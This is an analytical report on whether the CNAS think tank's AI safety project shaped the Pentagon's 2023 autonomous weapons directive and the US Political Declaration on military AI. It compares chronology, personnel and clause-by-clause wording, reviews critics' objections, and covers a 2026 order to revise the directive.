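# The Influence of CNAS's AI Safety and Stability Project on DoD Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration on Military AI

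## The project, the people and the order of events

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank in Washington. Some of its researchers have written about weapons that choose their own targets for more than a decade. In early 2023 the US government issued two policies on that subject. On 25 January the Pentagon released a new version of Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The following month, in The Hague, the State Department announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A former CNAS fellow worked on both from inside the Pentagon, and CNAS had started a project on AI safety and stability a few months before their release. It is harder to determine how much influence this amounts to, and whose influence it was.

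### A directive and a declaration

A DoD directive is an internal order, not a law passed by Congress. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other part of the department. A deputy secretary of defense signed both the 2012 and the 2023 versions, and the department can rewrite or withdraw the directive. In a political declaration, governments state publicly how they intend to behave, and other governments may endorse the statement, but none takes on a legal duty. Some 58 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Military AI by late November 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*, though China and Russia had not.

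The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone is an example. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, wait for a radar signal that matches its onboard library, home in on the source and attack, according to Gregory Allen's commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" homing missile is semi-autonomous because a person picks the enemy aircraft before the missile steers itself. Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence, and the Harpy is decades old.

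The directive allows autonomous weapons, but designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. Certain autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding.

The 2012 directive also had renewal deadlines, which matter for any argument about who caused the 2023 revision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) gave officials five years to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current; otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022. In May 2017 the department updated office titles and references but did not change the policy. The department's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), the instruction in force at the time, also required officials to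 reissue any directive nearing its tenth anniversary if the department still needed it, and to cancel it if not. The office that manages directives could grant an extension; otherwise, it could start cancelling the directive on that anniversary.

So the Pentagon had to act on Directive 3000.09 around November 2022, regardless of who was in charge or what think tanks were publishing. The rule left the content open, so officials could have reissued the text almost unchanged. They could also have asked for more time, and the new version came out about nine weeks after the anniversary. The same instruction set out how a directive is revised: the responsible office circulates a draft, other offices agree or object on a standard comment form, the drafters work through the comments, and lawyers review the result. Other parts of the Pentagon could therefore object to any sentence the responsible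 office proposed.

### The CNAS project

CNAS launched its AI Safety and Stability Project on 17 August 2022 as a multi-year effort across five of its research programmes (CNAS 2022). It based the project on the premise that military AI could fail in unexpected ways and that one country's military choices could unsettle other countries. Researchers planned to look for ways to prevent and limit catastrophic AI failures, and to try to improve the Defense Department's processes for making sure that AI is safe, secure and trusted. They also planned to study compute governance, the use of control over advanced chips and computing power as a tool of AI policy.

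The project's work on Defense Department processes is most closely related to the directive, which consists largely of rules for testing and review. In the launch notice, CNAS also discussed norms for responsible adoption and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps, such as sharing information or agreeing on rules of conduct, that lower the risk of accidental war). Those topics fall within the Declaration's subject area. CNAS did not mention autonomous weapons or Directive 3000.09 there.

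The project's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that counts advanced AI among the risks it works on. Its website lists a three-year grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 for "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance". An earlier version of the page gave the amount as $4,816,710. *Center for a New American Security* (2022), a record of the same grant from the partner foundation Good Ventures, dates the award to July 2022. Neither funder names the project. The timing and purpose make this very probably the grant behind it, but some of the money may have paid for other AI work at CNAS. Good Ventures also lists a later three-year grant of $8,324,325.

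CNAS has since renamed the project AI Security and Stability and widened it. The project's current page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, lists five lines of work. Safe military AI remains one of them, and the others include Chinese decision-making on AI and the use of American economic tools to shape where AI spreads.

That page can mislead anyone trying to trace the project's influence, because its "Further Reading" list includes a report that the project did not produce. "AI and International Stability: Risks and Confidence-Building Measures", by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, the two people who matter most to this story, came out in early 2021, about a year and a half before the project began. Scharre thanked a different funder for it, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*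 (2021).

CNAS had been working on military AI for years with other grants. *Center for a New American Security*, Carnegie Corporation of New York's list of awards, includes a September 2018 grant for research on AI and international security. Another, from September 2021, paid for unofficial talks among experts from nuclear-armed states, who were to draft agreement texts on human control over nuclear launch decisions and on incidents between autonomous systems. Open Philanthropy had also given $101,187 for a CNAS working group on confidence-building measures for military AI.

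### Two careers

Scharre worked at the Pentagon before joining CNAS. When CNAS published his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), an annotated copy of the new directive, it said he had led the working group that drafted the original in 2012. By 2021 he was running CNAS's technology programme, and by the project's launch he was the think tank's director of studies. He is the only person CNAS quotes in the launch notice.

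Horowitz has taught political science at the University of Pennsylvania since 2007, and from 2020 he directed Perry World House, the university's global affairs centre. He spent 2013 in the Pentagon's policy office on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Michael C. Horowitz* records. The directive, first issued in 2012, comes from that office.

His formal title at CNAS was Adjunct Senior Fellow in the Technology and National Security Program, according to CNAS's *Michael Horowitz*, which gives no dates. He had the title by 2017, since Just Security's *Michael Horowitz* lists it alongside the rank of associate professor, which he held until that year. Defense One's *Author Archive* shows that he also directed a CNAS project on "ethical autonomy" and wrote with Scharre about keeping autonomous weapons under control. Still, his main job was at Penn,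 and CNAS was one of several think tanks he had ties to.

Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from April 2022 to August 2024, according to his curriculum vitae (Horowitz, 2024), starting as the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. In an interview with Allen, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (CSIS, 2024), he explained that Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, had created the office to bring together policy work on AI and autonomy, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. A separate office under the chief digital and AI officer was responsible for getting AI into use across the department. Horowitz's office dealt with what the technology was for, how it fitted the defence strategy and how it related to the rest of the government's work.

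Two parts of Horowitz's job bear directly on the 2023 policies. In remarks that Air Force Times reported in 2022, he said his office would manage policy on some of the extra reviews that certain weapons need. He also wanted the office to lead the policy side's work on diplomacy about new technologies, according to Inside Defense. Anyone in that post would have handled the directive, and probably something like the Declaration as well.

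In July 2023 the Pentagon merged the office with the one that plans future forces and promoted Horowitz to run the combined office as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* reported that he left the following summer to return to Penn. Slides from the Department of Defense describe the merged office as the department's lead on the Declaration, while the University of Pennsylvania credits Horowitz with writing it. Allen, speaking with Horowitz in person, called the Declaration a collaboration between the Defense and State Departments, so it may have had more than one author.

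### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2012 | The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09, drafted by Scharre's working group |
| 2013 | Horowitz spends a year in the Pentagon's policy office |
| By 2017 | Horowitz is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS |
| Early 2021 | CNAS publishes Scharre and Horowitz's report on confidence-building measures |
| April 2022 | Horowitz joins the Pentagon |
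| 17 May 2022 | Horowitz speaks in public about revising the directive |
| July 2022 | Open Philanthropy's grant to CNAS |
| 17 August 2022 | CNAS launches the project |
| 21 November 2022 | The directive turns ten |
| 25 January 2023 | The Pentagon reissues the directive |
| February 2023 | The State Department announces the Declaration |

The project cannot have sent Horowitz to the Pentagon or prompted the revision, because he was already there and the revision was already planned when the project began. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that, at a symposium on 17 May 2022, Horowitz pointed to the ten-year rule and called it an opportune time to take another look at the directive. A week later he gave an interview for Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, which reported that the new version was due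 later that year. CNAS launched the project almost three months after the interview.

The project existed for about five months before the new directive came out, from August 2022 to January 2023, and for about six months before the Declaration. In that time its researchers could have talked to Horowitz or commented on a draft. But so early in the project, they would have had little to add to what Scharre and others at CNAS had been saying about autonomous weapons for years, and Horowitz, who had written with Scharre, hardly needed a new project to learn his views.

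The chronology also complicates the case for the influence of CNAS as a whole, because ideas went from the Pentagon to the think tank before they came back. Scharre's group drafted the 2012 directive, including its definitions and its standard of human judgment, and he then took that experience to CNAS. Horowitz spent time in the policy office in 2013. If a CNAS paper published between the 2012 and 2023 directives shares a phrase with the later one, the most likely explanation may be that both took it from the 2012 text.

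### Four things that "influence" can mean

CNAS could have influenced these policies by supplying people, supplying ideas, causing particular wording, or causing a policy to exist at all. Each claim needs different proof, and each could be true of Horowitz, Scharre, or CNAS's earlier work without being true of the project.

Affiliations and dates show that a former CNAS fellow held the relevant Pentagon post, but the claim that CNAS supplied him would need testimony from the people who hired him, or other evidence that his CNAS work weighed heavily in their decision. His other qualifications included a chair at Penn, a well-known book on how militaries adopt new technology, and a previous year in the same part of the Pentagon.

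An idea in a government document can be credited to CNAS only if it appeared in CNAS's work first, was unusual enough that officials would not have picked it up elsewhere, and had some route from the authors to the drafters. One such route is documented, but to a different body, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up. Scharre and Horowitz both advised the commission, and at the CNAS event in March 2021 Horowitz said he was pleased that its final report had taken up some of their recommendations on confidence-building measures. He added that the commissioners had done their own research and "wrote whatever they wanted".

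Showing that the project influenced a policy's wording requires more detailed evidence. The most helpful evidence would be successive drafts, together with the comment forms on which Pentagon offices record their objections, or an account from someone who was present at the discussions. A matching phrase in two published documents is weaker evidence, especially when the same person worked on both. If Horowitz used an expression at CNAS in 2021 and the Pentagon used it in 2023, he may have brought it with him, and he might have done the same if he had written the earlier piece at Penn.

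It is hardest to establish that a policy would not exist without CNAS. The ten-year rule is a strong rival explanation for the revised directive, so anyone who credits CNAS would have to show that the Pentagon would otherwise have cancelled the directive or let it lapse. The Declaration is a more open case because no rule required the United States to issue one. The relevant evidence is who proposed it, when, and where they got the idea.

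## What the wording of the directive shows

Without successive drafts or comment forms, the best available test is to compare the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive and ask where each new clause could have come from. Most of the new clauses have an obvious source inside the Pentagon. If CNAS influenced the wording at all, it most likely did so in the few that do not.

### What stayed and what changed

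The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is the same in both versions. Scharre wrote in his annotated copy that changing it would have been very significant, because the US government had made it a centrepiece of its position in United Nations talks. The definition of an autonomous weapon is also the same, except that the word "human" before "operator" was removed. Both versions include the senior review and require realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's news story, also described the core of the policy as unchanged.

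| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| Person at the controls | "Human operator" | "Operator", meaning a person |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
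| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Modified weapons | No separate rule | New review after a substantial change |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those that protect crewed platforms and bases | Also those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Help for reviewers | None | A working group |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention | Ethical principles; duties for the chief digital and AI officer |
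| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

Some changes tighten the policy. The 2012 directive required an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The 2023 version adds a geographic limit, which Scharre reads as ruling out weapons that can roam without bounds in time and space. It also requires reviewers to consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

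Other changes loosen the directive. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Under a new passage in the definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not to zero.

The 2012 directive also had a sentence barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version omits it. The practical effect may be small, because a drone built to choose targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, and any weapon with such a mode now needs senior review unless an exemption covers it.

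### Two weapons and the senior review

Some crewed warships have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects a missile, selects it and fires, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun counts as an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets, but it doesn't need senior review. The Department of Defense exempts weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select and fire only at "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. Acquisition staff still have to record why the exemption applies, and the gun still goes through testing and a legal review.

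Suppose the navy then puts the same gun on a ship with no crew. The 2012 version required senior approval for that step. The 2023 version exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels and, as Scharre noticed, does not limit that exemption to defence against sudden or massed attacks.

A loitering munition that picks its own targets, like the Harpy, is harder to get approved. Its operator chooses an area and a type of radar to attack, but not a particular radar. The 2023 version defines a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. A type of radar is also a general class, so the munition is autonomous, not semi-autonomous. None of the exemptions applies, because the munition seeks out and destroys targets rather than jamming them or defending a ship or base.

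Three officials must therefore approve the munition before formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify seven points, up from five in 2012. These include whether the design leaves commanders and operators room for judgment, how it deals with risks to non-targets, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review.

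Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials review the results. They must verify that tests have shown engineers can quickly reprogram the munition if it behaves in unintended ways, that training is adequate, that someone will monitor the munition for changes once it is in service, and that the full legal review is complete. If the munition's makers later change its algorithms or intended targets enough to put it outside the original approval, it has to go through both stages again.

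The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version joined the list of officials who could ask for a waiver with "and", but the 2023 version uses "or". Scharre pointed out that, in theory, one of them can now ask without the others' agreement. The 2023 version also no longer exempts legal review from the waiver, but another section orders the military services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not cover that section. A waiver would therefore free the three senior officials from checking that the legal review had been done, but the lawyers would still have to do it.

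It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the process. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an unnamed defence official would not discuss individual weapons.

### Where the new wording came from

Many of the changes brought the text into line with the Pentagon's structure and policies. The department split its acquisition, technology and logistics office in two in 2018, so the new version gives each half one stage of the review. In 2022, the department created the post of chief digital and AI officer. That officer must now monitor cybersecurity in these weapons, a role similar to one the 2012 version gave the chief information officer. The new officer must also issue guidance on testing AI and help turn the department's ethical principles into requirements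 that engineers can test.

The principles date from February 2020 and call for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2023 directive reprints them in full. Its new requirement that relevant staff be able to understand and audit the technology closely follows the "traceable" principle. Scharre thought the revision had to clarify how the directive and the principles fitted together, because nobody had yet done so. Any competent drafter would have made these changes, even without reading CNAS's papers.

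Some of the wording changes have equally ordinary explanations. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so replacing "human operator" with "operator" does not allow machines to supervise machines. The unnamed official said at the January briefing that "will" had replaced "shall" to comply with the department's style guide.

The drafters also cut several uses of the word "control". According to the official, they did so for technical accuracy and because people had asked how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch notes that American diplomats had repeatedly objected to the word in international talks on autonomous weapons. The cuts are therefore consistent with the government's existing position, and a think tank's influence isn't needed to explain them.

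The working group and the flow chart address problems officials had using the first version. An office with a weapon that might need review had no clear place to ask. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, adds that some leaders in the department had seen the process as a barrier to developing any autonomous systems. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group would collect the information needed by senior officials, who would still make the decisions. All its members must be government employees or serving members of the military, so CNAS staff cannot join.

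One procedural detail does connect the directive directly to Horowitz. Offices must send their requests for review to the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the position he held when the directive came out. But this detail reflects his position, and the directive would probably have included it under another director.

That leaves the rule on modified weapons, the geographic limit, the risk to non-targets and the definition of a specific target group. The rule on modified weapons has plausible outside explanations. Kahn connects it to developers' continued updates to technology after a weapon enters service, and Human Rights Watch connects it to complaints that early armed drones had escaped review because they began as surveillance aircraft. The other three additions have less clear origins and are more interesting as evidence, because the drafters could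 have updated every office title and policy reference without them.

Scharre and Horowitz wrote two papers for CNAS in 2015, one on autonomy in weapons and the other on meaningful human control, the standard that many campaigners and governments prefer. These papers are the natural place to look for a CNAS source for the 2023 directive's wording, but a match would be evidence of influence only if the wording was not already in the 2012 version.

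The 2023 version of the directive does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which is the second paper's subject and the most recognisable expression associated with it, so the phrase cannot help trace the paper's influence. Its absence does not show that the drafters rejected the paper's ideas, since the paper could examine the phrase without recommending it.

The definition of "specific target group" is the best remaining candidate for wording that CNAS shaped. Scharre called it the directive's most significant clarification because it helps settle how much a weapon can do by itself before it counts as autonomous. He had led the group that put the term into the 2012 text, and he wrote that it had caused considerable confusion. Whether the 2015 papers anticipated the new definition is an open question, and until someone shows that they did, they are not evidence that CNAS shaped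 the wording. Officials who had to apply the policy could also have seen the need for a definition themselves, since the policy used the term without defining it.

Scharre's annotations make it less likely that he was closely involved in the revision. He often has to infer the drafters' intentions, as an outsider would. He writes that they changed their account of the review process "presumably" to make it clearer, and that it "seems safe to assume" that people in the department had wanted more guidance. He cites the ethical principles, the reorganisations and advances in technology as reasons for changes, but not CNAS. The annotations do not rule out a role, since a person who had commented privately on a draft might well not mention it.

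### The objection that it does too little

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 directive and welcomed the geographic limit, but thought the department had missed its chance to fix the first version. Officials can still seek a waiver. Nobody has explained what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. The policy allows exports, after which the United States loses exclusive control of the weapons, and it does not cover the CIA or domestic law enforcement.

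Their larger complaint is that the directive does not ban anything outright. An autonomous weapon that targets people can go ahead if the senior officials approve it. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits such weapons and any that operate without meaningful human control, and that regulates the rest. It counts more than 70 countries that consider a new treaty necessary.

Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that critics have misunderstood the directive's purpose. It identifies which weapons need scrutiny before development beyond the checks that every weapon faces, but neither permits nor prohibits any particular type. She points out that Human Rights Watch had described the 2012 version as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, although it restricted neither development nor use.

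She is right about the purpose, and it is unfair to judge an internal review procedure as if it were a failed treaty. But her reply does not address the narrower complaints. A vague standard and a broad waiver could weaken a review process even if it was never meant to ban anything.

One of the narrower complaints, about the definition of an unintended engagement, is less convincing. The 2012 version covered force that damaged people or objects the operator had not meant to target. The new version refers to force "against" them, and Human Rights Watch fears that it no longer covers a strike on the right target that also harms civilians. But its quotation of the definition omits a later clause, present in both versions, that counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement. The official at the briefing said the department had meant to broaden the definition.

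### The order to rewrite it

The 2023 directive could have remained in force for ten years. But on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the secretary of war, his administration's title for the defense secretary, to issue an update within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires an annual review of the directive to keep up with changes in AI.

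The memorandum does not specify which clauses should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might suggest a lighter senior review. It also calls for rigorous testing, for AI that people can monitor and correct, and for respect for the chain of command. Officials could cite it to support quite different revisions. Even the definitions are in dispute again. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they needed only an update.

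Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians. He also worried that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in haste, to get an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including what would prevent friendly fire, whether the department had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on civilian harm.

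NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that he had yet to hear back. But a defence official told the outlet that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Neither version of the directive requires a person to approve each strike, if that is what the official meant.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from that week, still described the update as forthcoming. As of early December, there was no reliable public record that the Pentagon had issued one. It may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without publishing it.

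The department has meanwhile been reorganising its work on drones. A memo of 30 November set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The article does not mention the directive, but a story about setting up a command might not mention it anyway. The January 2023 version of the directive remains the latest publicly known version.

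## What the wording of the Political Declaration shows

Horowitz and Scharre suggested something like the Declaration in a CNAS report two years earlier, so CNAS's influence is easier to imagine here than in the directive. But most of the Declaration's measures restate existing Pentagon policies, and it omits the report's most distinctive proposals.

### One signatory, then sixty

The State Department released the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, told delegates that the American approach was one of "responsible speed", according to the American Society of International Law's *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). No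 other country publicly endorsed the text at the time, but 57 governments at the summit, including China's, agreed on a separate and less detailed "call to action".

The United States then negotiated a new version with other governments. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it (Steene and Jenks 2023, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). Three weeks later the count was 47 (Vergun 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). The most recent figure available is 60 (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

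### Ten measures, mostly from the Pentagon

The Declaration covers every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll. States promise to minimise only "unintended" bias because some bias may be deliberate. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that screens officers for promotion, which an army might design to favour air-defence specialists.

The table compares the final text of the declaration with the February wording. The final text is from *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), and the February wording is from *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (Inside Unmanned Systems).

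| What states should do (November 2023) | Change since February 2023 | Closest earlier Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Have their militaries adopt and implement the principles | No request to publish them | Ethical principles of 2020 |
| Take steps such as legal reviews to comply with international law | New line on using AI to protect civilians | Law of war programme |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Oversight must be "effective" and "appropriate" | Senior review under the directive |
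| Minimise unintended bias | "Proactive" steps, not "deliberate" ones | "Equitable" principle |
| Have staff exercise appropriate care | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" gone | "Responsible" principle |
| Make methods and data transparent and auditable | Transparency added, but only for a state's own defence staff | "Traceable" principle |
| Train users to understand a system's limits | Warning about over-trusting machines added | Training rules in the directive |
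| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Almost none | "Reliable" principle |
| Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Almost none | "Reliable" principle |
| Put safeguards against failure in place | The ability to shut a system down is now an example, not a requirement | "Governable" principle |

The resemblance to the ethical principles is often close. The measure on auditing lists methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation, the same four items in the same order as the "traceable" principle. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the Declaration, and his co-author Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser who did not, trace the measure on bias to the "equitable" principle. They also cite the directive's senior reviews as an example of the oversight that states should provide. Michael Depp, then a research associate working on AI safety and stability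 at CNAS, took a similar view in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), writing that the first draft "essentially restated the principles from other U.S. policy documents".

Other governments probably prompted some of the later changes. The Pentagon's phrase "deliberate steps" against bias became "proactive steps", the wording in NATO's principles for military AI. The negotiators also removed a line about applying the measures to exports of military AI. They cut "appropriate levels of human judgment" too, the phrase with the clearest link to anyone at CNAS, which Scharre's working group had put into the directive in 2012. The final text still calls for a responsible human chain of command and "context-informed judgments" by trained personnel.

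The February version had twelve measures. Two were later dropped from the list, but one of them, a pledge to keep discussing the subject, moved to the commitments at the end of the document. Depp wrote mistakenly that the states had abandoned this pledge.

The other was the clause on nuclear weapons, which the negotiators dropped altogether. It had called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Depp says it was dropped because many of the countries joining the Declaration did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. This is plausible, but he cites no source, and Steene and Jenks do not discuss the omission.

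### What Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) is mainly concerned with wars that nobody intends. If machines fight faster than people can follow, a minor accident could grow into a major battle before anyone steps in. AI systems that do well in tests can fail badly when conditions change, and a military that fears falling behind may cut its testing short. A human patrol can understand that it should defend disputed territory without starting a war, but a drone follows its programming even when the instructions no longer make sense. Its commanders may be unable to recall it once they lose contact, and if it opens fire, the other side cannot easily tell whether it was following orders or malfunctioning. Horowitz and Scharre saw the gravest danger in nuclear operations, where engineers have little real data for training a warning system and people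 may trust its alarms too readily.

Their remedy, confidence-building measures, came from the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their navies harassing each other at sea. Rivals can adopt such measures without giving up weapons, as long as they share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The record is mixed. India and China had several such agreements and still fought on their border in 2020, but both sides mostly kept to a rule against using firearms, which probably saved lives.

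Horowitz and Scharre set out thirteen possible measures for military AI as ideas for study, without advocating any particular one. The most developed is an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 naval rules, that would govern how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces. Each country could check the other's compliance by watching what its drones do, even though it cannot inspect their code. One possible rule is that uncrewed craft never fire first. Governments could also set up a hotline for incidents.

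Militaries might mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals so that others know what they are facing. That would work only if militaries had good reason to signal truthfully, and a marking that others trusted but misread could be worse than none. Governments could also declare some areas off limits, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. But the most dangerous places are often disputed, and pulling forces back from them might look like giving up a claim.

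Even the proposals on testing carry a risk, because a rival that learns to test its AI properly will field better weapons. An agreement on human control over nuclear launches would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if a country's leaders are dead. A state might want such a system if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack.

### Which proposals reached the Declaration

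| CNAS report, January 2021 | February 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Promote norms for responsible use | Yes | Yes |
| Code of conduct or statement of principles | The Declaration is one | The Declaration is one |
| Unofficial talks between academics | No | No |
| Talks between militaries | General discussions only | General discussions only |
| Public emphasis on testing | Yes | Yes |
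| Openness about how militaries test AI | No specific measure | Partly: "appropriate information" on implementation |
| International testing standards | A general call for rigour, no common standard | The same |
| Shared civilian research on AI safety | No | No |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | No | No |
| Marking of autonomous systems | No | No |
| Areas off limits to autonomous systems | No | No |
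| Human control over nuclear launches | Yes, in broader terms | No |
| Ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | No | No |

The Declaration most closely matches the CNAS report in its form. Horowitz and Scharre had discussed a written set of principles that need not be legally binding, and thought that a statement by like-minded countries could have some value even without all the major powers. This fairly describes what the United States produced. But in late 2021, some months before Horowitz joined the Pentagon, American diplomats at UN talks on autonomous weapons had already recommended a non-binding code of conduct, according to the American Society of International Law's account. They may have read the CNAS report, but they were also following a long-standing American preference for voluntary rules.

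The overlap on norms is even weaker evidence, because the CNAS report uses the Pentagon's 2020 principles as its example of a government promoting norms and reprints them in an appendix. Where the report and the Declaration share language on norms, that language comes from the Pentagon's principles.

The nuclear clause also has a closer source. The United States, Britain and France made the same commitment in almost identical words in a joint statement of July 2022, and the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of that year contains a similar one. The idea was not new in 2021 either, as Horowitz and Scharre quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had rejected automated nuclear retaliation in 2019 when he was head of the Pentagon's AI centre.

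The Declaration has no rules for incidents, markings or prohibited areas. Such rules would have been much better evidence of CNAS influence, since nothing in the Pentagon's principles or the directive resembles them. The directive does include a geographic limit, but it does not close an area to autonomous systems in general. The absence of these rules doesn't mean that officials rejected them. They are mostly ways to manage encounters between rival forces, so they would be out of place in a statement of good practice. In 2026, Horowitz was still recommending an incidents agreement as a separate step from the Declaration, which he called an existing confidence-building measure.

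### Who drafted it

The State Department ran the diplomacy, but the Pentagon played a large part in drafting the text. Steene was a senior adviser on autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's policy office, where Horowitz was a colleague. He and Jenks credit many civilian and military people in both departments, along with allies and partners.

At the CSIS event in January 2024, Horowitz also shared credit for the Declaration across the US government and claimed no particular credit for his office. He said the Declaration contained the kind of good-governance measures that Pentagon policy sets out in more detail, and described a "through line" from the department's own policies to its diplomacy. The University of Pennsylvania's account implies that he drafted the Declaration. Even if he did, a Pentagon official drafting quickly would naturally draw on Pentagon policy, and the text is consistent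 with that.

### Voluntary rules or a treaty

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons thought the United States was offering the Declaration in place of something stronger. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the Declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN discussions. A campaign official called it an attempt to "radically undermine" efforts towards a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was more positive about the Declaration but agreed that it fell short.

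Depp replied to the campaigners in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023). He argued that treaty talks had stalled while the technology advanced, and that voluntary norms could spread faster without ruling out a later treaty and might even become its blueprint. Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force general, feared that the United States was accepting limits the law did not require. Depp answered that an unpredictable weapon is no use to a commander anyway.

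Stalled UN talks are an awkward argument for an American policy, because the United States helped to stall them. A clear majority of states in the UN expert group wanted a binding agreement, but the group works by consensus, and the United States was among those opposed. The Declaration received sixty endorsements partly because it contains little that a responsible military would refuse.

Still, there is little sign that the Declaration drew countries away from a treaty. The final text is "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere. Austria, which had proposed negotiating a binding agreement in 2018, agreed to help chair the Declaration's working groups. The more realistic worry is that the United States could point to the Declaration whenever others pressed it to accept binding rules.

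### After the launch

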